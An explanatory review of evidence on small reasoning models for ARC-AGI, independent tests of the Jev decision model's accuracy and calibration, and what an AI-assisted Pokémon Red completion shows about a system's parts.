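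The identifiers also complicate the claim about size. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts 27.3 million parameters in HRM's network and 448.7 million in its table of identifiers. Training sets both, so by the usual definition the model has 476 million parameters. The smaller number is a fair guide to the amount of computation, because the network looks up only one identifier at a time, but it leaves out 94% of what the model has stored. The table holds roughly 467,000 numbers for each of the 960 puzzles, six times as many as CompressARC has in total.

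HRM's developers told ARC Prize that earlier versions had read the examples directly instead of using identifiers. They said this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did significantly better on the small official one. They also said that switching back would be a complex engineering challenge, and that they were working to separate training from answering so that they could enter the foundation's 2025 contest. ARC Prize did not try to reproduce the developers' comparison of the two methods.

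HRM's score largely held up, since ARC Prize approximately reproduced the public result and the hidden one was not far below it. Sapient's explanation for the score did not hold up, because a plain transformer in the same training loop did almost as well. The suggestion of general-purpose reasoning also failed, at least for this version, which can't attempt a new puzzle without further training. The developers have since used the design in HRM-Text, a language model with a billion parameters, which Engdahl and colleagues cite as having strong results in knowledge, reading and mathematics.

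### A simpler model with 7 million parameters

In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It drops the brain analogy and replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network. The network keeps a current answer and a set of working notes stored as numbers. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds.

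TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau also published the kind of ablation table that the HRM paper lacked. These results are for very hard Sudoku puzzles, after training on 1,000 examples:

| Version | Puzzles solved | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, best version for Sudoku | 87.4% | 5 million |
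| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% | 10 million |
| Four layers instead of two, fewer updates | 79.5% | 10 million |
| With self-attention | 74.7% | 7 million |
| Two cycles of two note updates | 73.7% | 5 million |
| Training on only the last two updates, as in HRM | 56.5% | 5 million |
| HRM | 55.0% | 27 million |

The biggest difference comes from a training shortcut in HRM, which saves memory by using only the last two of the six updates in each round to adjust its parameters. Wang and colleagues justified this with a theorem that applies once the network's state has settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the state probably hasn't settled by then. Training TRM on a full cycle of updates instead added almost 31 points.

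The table also shows why the result of an ablation on one task may not apply to another. Self-attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position draw on information from all the others, lowered TRM's Sudoku score by almost 13 points. But it raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from 29.6% to 44.6% and the score on large mazes from zero to 85.3%. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran most of the ablations on Sudoku, so they provide little evidence about which parts of TRM matter for ARC-AGI.

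ARC Prize retrained TRM using the published recipe, and the model scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.76 per puzzle, and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.10 per puzzle. TRM's scores fell less from their published values than HRM's had. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder benchmark, the drop from the published 7.8% to 6.2% amounts to about two puzzles.

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested ARC Prize's trained copy of HRM on the 400 public puzzles. With a single attempt at each puzzle and no altered copies or voting, the model scored 29.25%, so voting over 1,000 copies added 10.75 points to reach 40%. Repeated refinement at test time added much less, raising the score from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% after the last. This fits ARC Prize's finding that HRM's refinement loop helps mostly during training.

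TRM's network has only 6.8 million parameters, but the model also has a table of 448.7 million identifier parameters. Training it takes considerable computing power. Jolicoeur-Martineau used four high-end H100 processors for about three days to train it on ARC-AGI. Neri and colleagues trained versions of HRM, TRM and a related model on a single processor with far less computing, and almost none of the models' answers were completely correct.

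New puzzles remain a problem. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes preparing a TRM for ARC Prize's contest, which allows 12 hours of computing. Answering took about one hour, leaving most of the rest for training on the contest's puzzles. This training seemed to require updating the network itself as well as the identifiers. Even so, the winning entry in 2025 combined TRM-based components with a larger model and scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize also awarded first prize to Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper.

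### BDH-CQ and the $0.0007 puzzle

In August 2026 the California company Pathway announced BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a reported cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. The model reads a puzzle's examples when it answers, without identifiers or further training. This removes HRM's main limitation, but it also makes the two costs hard to compare, because HRM's $1.48 includes training and BDH-CQ's figure does not.

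BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize treats scores on public puzzles as self-reported and verifies only scores on hidden ones. Engdahl and colleagues describe an "independent black-box audit" that reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters, but the auditors, Remigiusz Kinas of Bielik AI and Richard Zhong of New York University, are also co-authors of the paper. Pathway's press release (2026) quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, as having replicated the results, and also lists him among the company's investors and advisors. These checks make a simple error or an invented score unlikely, but everyone who ran them was connected to Pathway or its paper.

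The cost is less certain than the score. Pathway calculated it from 0.85 seconds of processor time at $3 an hour, which comes to $0.0007 per puzzle. But later in the paper, a run with the same score of 118 out of 400 costs $0.00265 per puzzle, almost four times as much. A cheaper setting costs $0.00088 per puzzle and solves 111. The paper doesn't explain why both figures are higher than the headline cost of $0.0007.

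Pathway mainly compares BDH-CQ with the low-effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scores 34.2%. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* puts Luna's cost at $0.008 per puzzle after a price cut. BDH-CQ is 11 times cheaper by the headline figure and about 3 times cheaper by the higher one. Either would be a real saving on these puzzles, but Luna is a general-purpose model, and Pathway (2026) acknowledges on its website that BDH-CQ is specialized for visual puzzles.

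Pathway left the evaluation puzzles' examples out of training, but it used private puzzles that outsiders can't inspect. BDH-CQ's 59% score on ConceptARC is weak evidence of skill on new puzzles, since the training data included ConceptARC material. Its 37% score on 400 newly generated puzzles is better evidence. The researchers matched these puzzles to the public set on measurable features, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

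More controlled tests exposed specific weaknesses. The model extended lines and copied shapes without error, even over distances and numbers beyond those in its examples. After examples with two to four bars, it could sort up to five by length almost perfectly, but with eight it got only 1 of 24 answers right. When a cue such as a coloured marker determined which of two rules applied, it solved 57% of the puzzles, compared with 100% when the cue made no difference.

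### Where ARC-AGI scores stand now

HRM roughly tied with o3-mini-high in 2025. In August 2026, TechRadar reported that two large general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reach 97–98% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle. That is three times HRM's score on the hidden puzzles, at less than half the cost.

Small recurrent models are much further behind on ARC-AGI-2. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) compared several, and TRM still scored highest, at 7.8%. By December 2025, a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%, at about $30 per puzzle. Stanford AIMS's *ARC-AGI* page now lists the public puzzles of both versions as saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them well.

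Large models may also have benefited from training on ARC data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor the code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believes that such familiarity is raising scores on both versions of the benchmark, though it could not tell by how much, and that even scores on hidden puzzles are affected because those puzzles resemble the public ones.

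ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 around new interactive games in which a system has to explore and work out the goal for itself. The harness matters more in these games than it did for the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses one harness that carries forward notes the model chose to keep and another that preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

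## What did independent tests of the Jev decision model find?

Independent testers can only send questions to Jev, the decision model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, and check its answers. TypeSafe runs Jev on its own servers and has not disclosed its size, design or training data, so outsiders cannot retrain it to study its parts, as they could with HRM.

### What goes in and what comes out

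A program sends Jev a "state", which is any text or data describing a situation, along with one or more questions about it. Jev answers each question separately. TypeSafe's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A Choice picks an option from a list, a Score places the situation on a scale of described levels, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) recorded an example in which Jev was given a support ticket from a customer whose payouts had bounced three times in a week. Jev assigned the ticket to the billing team with a probability of 0.97 and gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day. On a four-level frustration scale, it gave "Frustrated" a probability of 0.66 and reported an average level of 2.34. With the levels numbered from 0 to 3, that average is consistent with a probability of about 0.34 for "Angry"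 (0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34). Jev took 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model, took 1.38 seconds to write the same answers as text.

TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev and nothing for output. At about 950 tokens per decision, the average on one benchmark, a dollar buys roughly 25,000 decisions. Jev counts as a small model only because of this price. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) notes that the company describes it as "neither small nor an LLM". The low price doesn't prove that Jev costs little to run, and TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, concedes that the company can't prove it isn't subsidizing the price.

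TypeSafe advises customers to ask Jev only "gut-check" questions, which a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in ordinary code. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe also warns in its documentation that the model can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

### What TypeSafe claimed and what it published

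The main claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) are that Jev has "similar levels of intelligence" to existing language models on quick judgments, is about a hundred times faster and more efficient, attaches calibrated probabilities to its answers, and "can't hallucinate".

The last claim is true only in a narrow sense. Jev can't return an option that the caller didn't supply, so a program will never receive a malformed answer. It can still pick the wrong option, which is what most people would worry about.

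As evidence of Jev's intelligence, TypeSafe published results from its own tests of business workflows but no scores on public benchmarks. Four days after the launch, *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) noted that these tests measured how often Jev agreed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, not how often it was right. A model can agree with two others by sharing their mistakes, and it loses points whenever it is right and they are wrong. At that point, TypeSafe had not published a calibration curve, which would have compared Jev's stated probabilities with how often its answers were correct.

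In its October blog post *Jev*, which introduced version 1.14, TypeSafe repeated that it dislikes public benchmarks and shared some internal scores, warning that they were "likely biased towards our models". Keeping test questions private protects them from contamination, but customers then have to take the scores on trust.

Enthusiasm for Jev spread much faster than evidence about it. TypeSafe came out of stealth on September 15 with $40 million in seed funding led by the investment firm DCVC, according to AI Agents Simplified and Esfandiar (2026), in *The Dark Side of Jev*. Within five days, developers had created over 3,000 code repositories exploring the model, Botmonster Tech reported. Nervegna (2026) wrote in *Jev* that projects using the model took only about four days to fill the writer's social media feed. Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on Jev and similar models posted between September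 19 and 24, on subjects ranging from radiology reports to video games.

### How much faster and cheaper

TypeSafe advertised Jev as 193 times faster and 444 times cheaper than leading language models. Ibryam notes in *Jev and LLMs* (2026) that the company puts these gains at the high end of what it expects in practice.

In the papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, most of Jev's median response times were between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, within the range TypeSafe gives. How much money Jev saves depends mainly on which model it replaces. The launch post lists language models at $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, which is 5 to 238 times Jev's price before counting output. In one study, judging answers with Jev cost 0.36% of what it would have cost with GPT-6 Astra. But a research group that used Jev to manage telecom networks found it about 70% cheaper than a DeepSeek model in one paper and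 1.7 times more expensive per call in another, with a different workload.

Some of the savings also have little to do with Jev. In the first of those network studies, storing the answers to repeated requests cut the typical difference in response time to under a millisecond.

### First place on JevBench

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) presents version 1.2 of JevBench, a benchmark the site built itself and scored on September 20. The site tested 21 systems on up to 534 decisions each, including 220 hard ones, and rated them from 0 to 100 on intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four ratings (the fourth root of their product), so one low rating pulls it down sharply. Jev came first among the 17 systems that qualified for a ranking.

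| System | Rank | Overall | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Price per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 1 | 75.4 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | $0.040 |
| SemIf (Qwen3.5-4B) | 2 | 74.7 | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | about $0.022 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 11 | 66.2 | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | $0.242 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14 | 60.9 | 90 | 68 | 82 | 27 | $0.264 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 | 57.8 | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | $0.594 |
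| classifier.dev | unranked | 84.8 | 90 | 78 | 88 | 84 | about $0.0033 |

Luna and DeepSeek beat Jev on intelligence and on calibration, which is Jev's main selling point. Jev ranks above them mostly because of its price. Without the cost rating, the geometric means would be 87.9 for Luna, 87.5 for DeepSeek and 85.4 for Jev. Luna costs about six times as much as Jev in this test, far less than the advertised 444 times, because it is a relatively cheap model running at low effort.

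The bottom row shows how much the cost rating matters. Classifier.dev is a service that runs Jev, so Benchmark Heaven left it out of the ranking. The service scored more than nine points higher than Jev, mainly because the benchmark priced it as a monthly subscription used to the limit.

Jev's lead over second-place SemIf is also uncertain, because it is only 0.7 points and Benchmark Heaven had to estimate SemIf's price and adjust its measured speed for the load on a real service. By October 5, Jev had dropped to third on JevBench, behind Cygnet and Winnow-12B, according to *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a Korean overview of open decision models.

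JevBench supports the claim that Jev offers an unusually good combination of accuracy, speed and price. Jev got all the easy decisions right and 99% of the standard ones, but only 74% of the hard ones.

### Harder judgments

Almeida's claim of similar intelligence is weakest on difficult questions. Tang and Zheng collected comparisons with stronger models, mostly from Jev's first nine days. The gaps between Jev and those models are in accuracy points, except for social-science labels and crash reports, which use F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

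| Task | Compared with | Jev's deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers, RewardBench | GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 |
| Judging answers, JudgeBench | GPT-6 Astra | 14.6 |
| Judging answers, hard RM-Bench pairs | GPT-6 Astra | 19.8 |
| Interpreting contracts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 |
| Extracting facts from crash reports | Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Labelling texts for social science | Best of 19 models on each task | 11.6 (median) |

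The last comparison puts Jev at a disadvantage, because the best of 19 models on any one task scored highest partly by luck. But several of the papers that found Jev level with stronger models used tests too easy to show a difference. In one, Jev and several language models all scored 100 out of 100 on a test that repeated the same 20 scientific choices five times.

*Jev-ToM* (2026) summarizes a broader study by Deußer and colleagues, who tested Jev on 37 datasets. They found that it did well on many tasks but less well on some sets of labels and some kinds of judgment. This variation fits the pattern in the table, and it makes an average over many tasks a poor guide to how Jev will do on a particular one.

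Jev's answers can also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. Almeida promises similar answers for similar inputs, and identical requests nearly always get the same answer; in one study, only 4 of 510 labels changed on a repeat. But when researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between the two definitions, Jev became much worse at telling the two kinds of case apart, apparently because the names influenced it more than the definitions did. The chance that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, where 50% is guessing.

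### Thirty poker decisions

In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (2026), the programmer backnotprop tested Jev's judgment with poker, because a program called a solver can calculate the correct play. The test used a single flop, the first three shared cards. Ordinary code worked out the odds and named Jev's hand, so Jev didn't need to do arithmetic. Across 30 random situations, Jev's choice matched the solver's preferred action 63% of the time.

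That figure is compatible with very different levels of skill. Nineteen matches out of 30 give a standard error of 8.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 360 situations, and the result would still cover only one flop. Some situations offered just two actions, so a random choice would match the solver half the time, although others offered a full menu of bets. Agreement is also a crude measure of poker skill because deviating from the solver can lose anything from almost nothing to the whole stack.

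So the test can't establish whether Jev is good at poker in general. backnotprop tried five phrasings and got 63% with each, so the result probably wasn't caused by an unlucky choice of wording, but the phrasings all used the same situations.

A separate part of the test is more informative. Jev held a straight while three spades were showing, so an opponent with two more spades would have a flush and win. When backnotprop supplied the opponent's exact cards and asked whether Jev's hand was better, it gave these probabilities:

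| Opponent's hand | Jev's hand actually ahead? | Jev's probability of being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Flush (A♠8♠) | No | 0.71 |
| Flush (A♠K♠) | No | 0.62 |
| Flush (10♠8♠) | No | 0.84 |
| Three nines | Yes | 0.88 |
| Nothing | Yes | 0.94 |

Jev was wrong about all three flushes and chose to bet everything in all five cases. These errors are far from what a customer might expect after being promised that the model does not hallucinate. However, Jev gave both winning hands higher probabilities than all three losing ones, so a cutoff of 0.86 would have separated them. Five cases from one board are too few to rely on, but other tests also found that Jev ranked cases well while giving wrong probabilities.

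Jev's poker decision improved when code did more of the reasoning. Jev still chose to go all in after the input was changed to mention that three cards of one suit were showing. When the input named the opponent's hand as "Flush, Ace high", Jev switched to checking, with a probability of 58%. Adding to the input that Jev was behind and that no remaining card could save it raised this to 88%. Jev could apparently use the fact that the opponent had a flush, but could not work it out from the cards. This fits TypeSafe's own advice to break questions into simple ones, but it also means that customers have to know which steps Jev can't do.

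### Sorting the news

The newsletter Future Shock tested Jev on one of its own tasks, deciding which incoming stories an editor should look at first. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) describes two comparisons. The first used 220 past stories, 79 of which the newsletter had marked as important, and counted how many of those 79 each system ranked in the top half. A random order would place about 40 there. Jev placed 49, a newer rival from Perplexity placed 56, and two scores already stored in the newsletter's system placed 57 and 64.

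On October 17, Future Shock compared Jev 1.14 with its own current scoring rules, which are written in ordinary code, on 169 stories. Each method picked 85 stories. The rules found 50 of the 59 important ones and Jev found 39, while random selection would find about 30. Jev therefore achieved 32% of the possible improvement over random selection, and the rules achieved 69%.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Jev missed 20 important stories and the rules missed 9, a difference of about two standard errors even if they never missed the same story. A bigger problem, Zinner cautions, is that the labels came from earlier editorial decisions, not fresh, independent judgments. A partly automated process had marked the stories, so rules from the same newsroom may reproduce its preferences. The stored score that found 64 stories may also have used information that the models didn't get, and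 the second comparison left out 51 stories with several sources.

Those caveats make the result weak evidence about which system has better news judgment. They matter less for Future Shock's decision, because the newsletter wants stories its own editors consider important, and its existing rules already find most of them. The test is therefore evidence about whether Jev is worth adding to a system that already works, which TypeSafe's comparison with expensive language models doesn't measure.

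### Reranking search results

Jev did better at a more standard kind of ranking. Search engines often collect candidate pages with a fast method and then use a slower model, called a reranker, to sort them by relevance. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) compared Jev with an older language model, FLAN-UL2, and three cross-encoders, which are networks that read a query and a document together. On average, Jev and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter decision model both ranked results better than all four.

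*System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) compares open decision models with rerankers that other developers built from the same starting networks. This is a stricter baseline because a better starting network can't explain a win. The decision models did not outperform the rerankers, and better probabilities did not make up for worse ranking.

The two studies are compatible, because Jev can beat several established rerankers even if training a network for decisions offers no advantage over training the same network for search. Lin's result is the relevant one for a customer with no reranker, and it is among the best independent results for Jev.

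### Why a probability can be right for one company and wrong for another

Calibration means that a model's stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out that calibration describes groups of answers and guarantees nothing about any single answer.

Whether Jev's probabilities are correct also depends on the data. Suppose half of one company's mail is spam, and Jev correctly gives a certain kind of message a 0.7 probability of being spam, which is odds of 7 to 3. At another company, spam and other mail look the same as at the first, but only a tenth of the mail is spam. The odds of spam before reading a message are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for every kind of message are nine times lower. For this kind they are 7 to 27, a probability of 21%. Jev receives the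 same text from both companies and gives 0.7 each time, which cannot be right for both.

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) makes this argument and concludes that customers should treat Jev's outputs as scores for ranking, not as probabilities. The argument applies to any model that judges data it has never seen, including the language models Jev competes with. It doesn't rule out good calibration on average across customers, and a customer could try describing its own mail in the state. But Molas also cites an error that a change of data doesn't explain, in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads even though the prompt contained the true probability.

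Independent tests mostly found that Jev was overconfident. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort messages into 77 categories. Answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. In Lin's search test, only 66% of the results that Jev rated above 0.9 were relevant.

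One study in Tang and Zheng's review used Jev to detect misbehaviour by AI systems. The average gap between stated and actual frequencies was under 5 points when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median benchmark had a gap of almost 17 points. The pooled gap was smaller because overestimates on some benchmarks cancelled out underestimates on others.

Adding up Jev's probabilities also overcounts very rare events. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, found that Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers, so every answer was at least 0.01. If something happens in one report out of 1,000, then 100,000 reports contain about 100 cases, but Jev's probabilities would add up to at least 1,000.

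### What a few labelled examples can repair

People can correct much of the overconfidence by labelling a sample of their own data and adjusting the probabilities to fit it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that they add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 become 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. Islam fitted T on 50 labelled messages and reduced the calibration error by a third.

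Molas recommends Platt scaling, which corrects probabilities using two numbers, a and b. For a yes-or-no question, it converts the probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and replaces them with a × log-odds + b. a corrects probabilities that are too extreme, and b corrects for a different share of positive cases. In the spam example, a = 1 and b = −ln 9 would correct every probability at the second company. Molas thinks a few hundred examples can be enough to choose a and b. Lin used 2,257 search results from one year's test, and the correction also removed much of the error on a later test.

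Neither method changes the order in which Jev ranks yes-or-no cases, as long as a is positive. Recalibration therefore can't help where Jev fails to separate good cases from bad ones. Tang and Zheng note that on one task about empathy, Jev's answers were highly confident but barely better than guessing. A correction that works for one workload may not work for another. In a study of Jev as a judge of other models' answers, the best temperature differed widely between workloads.

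*System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* also reports that wording the question to match the definition of relevance used for the labels improved calibration, even in models not trained to make decisions. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the error measure fell from 0.383 to 0.231.

TypeSafe's claim is therefore too strong as a general promise, though Jev's probabilities are still useful. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested Jev on seven political science studies, calls them potentially Jev's most important contribution, partly because some companies don't report their language models' probabilities. In the social-science comparison that Tang and Zheng describe, Jev was better calibrated than most language models asked to state their confidence, but worse than the best three. Adjusting the temperature made some cheap language models better calibrated than Jev.

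### Open imitations

Much of Jev's interface is easy to copy, as *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) shows with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The program labels the options A to E, blocks every other token, and reads the probability the model gives each letter. Tahir warns that without further training, these probabilities reflect confidence about the next token more than the chance that the answer is right.

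By early October, there were 66 open attempts to reproduce Jev, according to the Korean overview, but none had yet overtaken it on a separate leaderboard, the Jev Decision Index. SemIf, the runner-up on JevBench, uses Tahir's basic approach on an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with no extra training, so it provides a baseline for measuring what TypeSafe added. Jev beats it by about 4 points on intelligence and 10 on calibration. This suggests that Jev improves on the basic approach, but that others can come close to its abilities.

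Some copies are much less reliable than their scores suggest. When Benchmark Heaven reversed the order of "yes" and "no" for another system built on the same 4-billion-parameter model, the system's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 72% to 21%. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes ways to correct such biases, including averaging the answers over several orders, which requires more computation.

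Tang and Zheng looked for evidence that the special output format improves accuracy, and found none. In one controlled comparison, a dedicated decision layer and the ordinary way of reading a model's token probabilities both averaged 76.1%. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 had no such baseline. Good training and a good underlying network seem to matter much more than the format, though nobody can check this for Jev itself.

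### Rivals from larger companies

Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 in October for sorting, routing and checking work (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*). *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) also lists Perplexity's Decider, Cloudflare's Clef, Liquid's d1 and a service from OpenAI.

Future Shock tested whether some of these rivals could recognize a list with no correct option. Decider, Clef, the smaller Clef Flash and Microsoft's model all chose "none of these" every time. The newsletter then offered separate options for "the answer is missing" and "there isn't enough information". In the 12 cases where the answer was missing, Microsoft's model and Clef Flash were right every time, Decider 9 times and Clef 4 times. With so few cases, only Clef's result clearly stands out.

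Another of its tests measured whether models could tell when a rule and some incomplete facts were enough to determine an answer. Jev recognized only 3 of 120 answerable cases, although it never labelled an unanswerable case as answerable. Clef Flash was best at ranking the cases, but it scored every answerable one below 0.5, so a program using that cutoff would have rejected them all. Saha warns that many developers use 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task. They could use a small labelled sample to choose a suitable cutoff.

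Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, updated its index on November 8. Three other decision models, Drex Max, GLiDE and Mammoth 27B, were at the top, within a point of one another. The cost of a million tasks ranged from $14 for Celeris to $859 for Clef. Less than two months after its launch, Jev no longer stood out for its low price or for providing a list of probabilities.

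### A useful classifier, oversold

Raschka (2026), who had built classifiers for years, was sceptical of Jev at first, thinking "I can easily build this myself", but found that it "actually works better than I thought." *Language Models for Text Classification* concludes that Jev handles many kinds of classification much faster and more cheaply than a large language model, but probably won't beat a classifier built for one narrow task.

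The case for Jev is strongest where the alternative is no classification at all. Paddo had 9,081 uncertain product matches that human reviewers were never going to get through. Jev sorted them in 13 minutes for 32 cents and marked about a fifth as ready to publish. It disagreed with a human reviewer only once, and paddo judged that Jev was right, but we can infer very little about its error rate from one disagreement.

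Jev can also handle the easy cases and pass uncertain ones to a better model. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, this combination scored 92.5 against 93.1 for GPT-6, at 57% of the cost. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. In another study, language models judged the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time.

The evidence supports Raschka's description of Jev as a fast and unusually general classifier, but not the launch claims that it matches leading models and that customers can use its probabilities without correction. Jev's clearest advantage is that it needs no labelled data, but correcting its probabilities requires some. Fifty labelled examples are enough to fit a temperature for this correction, but too few to include one from each of the 77 categories in Islam's test. A company with a simple yes-or-no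 task and a few hundred labelled examples could train a word-count classifier on them to see whether it still needs Jev.

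## What does it show when an AI finishes a video game?

Within two weeks of Jev's launch, the developer Christian Mathiesen had used it to finish Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. The player explores a region, trains a team of creatures, and has to defeat eight gym leaders and then a final series of opponents. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that this took under a week, whereas chatbots had "stalled for months". According to the same headline, Claude Opus 5, a large language model, coached Jev when it got stuck.

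Finishing a game proves that the whole system can do it. It is much weaker evidence about any single part of the system, and Jev was one of several parts.

### Who did what

Jev can only choose among options that a program gives it, so it can't play a game by itself. The work was divided like this:

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Reading the game and describing the situation | Mathiesen's program |
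| Listing the available options | Mathiesen's program |
| Knowing where to go next | A guide to the game |
| Getting out of dead ends | Claude Opus 5 |
| Picking one of the options | Jev |

Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* acknowledges that "JEV only knew where to go next because it had a guide." The line leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's company, Frigade, which sells an assistant that shows people the next step inside a piece of software. Mathiesen therefore had a reason to emphasize the guide, unlike most promoters, who have a reason to play down the harness. The code is public, so anyone can check what the model did and what the harness did.

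The guide supplied the route, which removed one of the hardest parts of the game. *On getting unstuck* recounts how Claude models had spent long stretches lost in places such as Mt. Moon, a cave near the start. With the guide, Jev mostly had to make the kind of quick judgment that TypeSafe recommends it for.

The contrast with chatbots is also out of date. Language models have been finishing Pokémon games since 2025, and *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Gemini 3 Pro completed one in 173 hours.

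In another project, *Jev plays The Oregon Trail*, Jev makes every choice in the 1990 game about crossing America by wagon, while a language model regularly advises it and writes strategy notes. New games start automatically, and a leaderboard lists every run, including those in which the whole party died or the program got stuck. It also shows how much each run used the language model and what that cost. This is a better record than a single finished game because it includes the failures. But the amount of advice doesn't measure its influence, since one early note about how much food to buy could decide the whole journey.

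### How retries let a weak player finish

Suppose a game has eight hard stages, like the eight gyms in Pokémon Red, and a player passes each one 30% of the time. If a single failure ends the game, the player finishes with probability 0.3⁸, or about once in 15,000 runs.

Now suppose the player may retry each stage, and let E be the average number of attempts needed to clear one. The player always makes a first attempt, and 70% of the time fails and starts the stage again, so E = 1 + 0.7E. That gives E = 1/0.3, or about 3.3 attempts per stage and 27 for all eight.

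Without retries, most of the 15,000 runs end at the first or second stage, but together they take about 22,000 stage attempts. When the same player can retry, it finishes with about 800 times fewer stage attempts.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of clearing all eight without a failure | Average stage attempts with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 30% | 1 in 15,000 | 27 |
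| 50% | 1 in 256 | 16 |
| 82% | 1 in 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 in 2.3 | 9 |

Every player in the table finishes given enough time, so finishing is weak evidence of skill. The number of attempts is much more informative. The 30% player needs 27 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 8, while the 90% player needs 9, with a standard deviation of 1. Even one run can tell the two players apart, provided the maker publishes the failed attempts.

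Pokémon Red is more forgiving than this calculation assumes. A player who loses a battle goes back to an earlier safe point with less money but keeps the experience the team has gained, so the next attempt is often easier.

Retries don't help, though, when the chance of passing is zero. A player that never tries to fetch a required item will stay stuck. If a single hint raises its chance to 30%, it will need only about three more attempts on average. Counting each model's decisions is therefore a poor way to divide the credit, because Opus 5 could have been essential even if it made a handful of suggestions and Jev made thousands of choices.

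### Keep the harness and change the player

A better way to find out what Jev contributed is to replace it:

1. Keep the program, the guide, the options and the retry rules the same, along with the rule for when Opus 5 helps.
2. Replace Jev with a random choice from the same options, then with a fixed rule such as "take the first option", then with another model.
3. Run each version several times with the same time limit.
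4. Compare how many runs finish, how many steps they take, and how often Opus 5 or a person has to intervene.

The random player needs to choose from Jev's options, because pressing random buttons is a far weaker baseline. In one reinforcement-learning project on Pokémon Red, billions of steps of random input never got the player out of the starting town. But a random player might get a long way if a program has already reduced the choices to a few sensible moves and a guide supplies the route.

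The number of interventions matters as much as the completion rate. If Opus 5 helps whenever the player is stuck, a bad player may finish as reliably as a good one but need more help. Suppose Jev finished ten runs out of ten, averaging 20,000 choices and 10 interventions, and a random player finished nine, averaging 60,000 choices and 45 interventions. Jev would have finished only slightly more often, but with a third as many choices and less than a quarter as many interventions.

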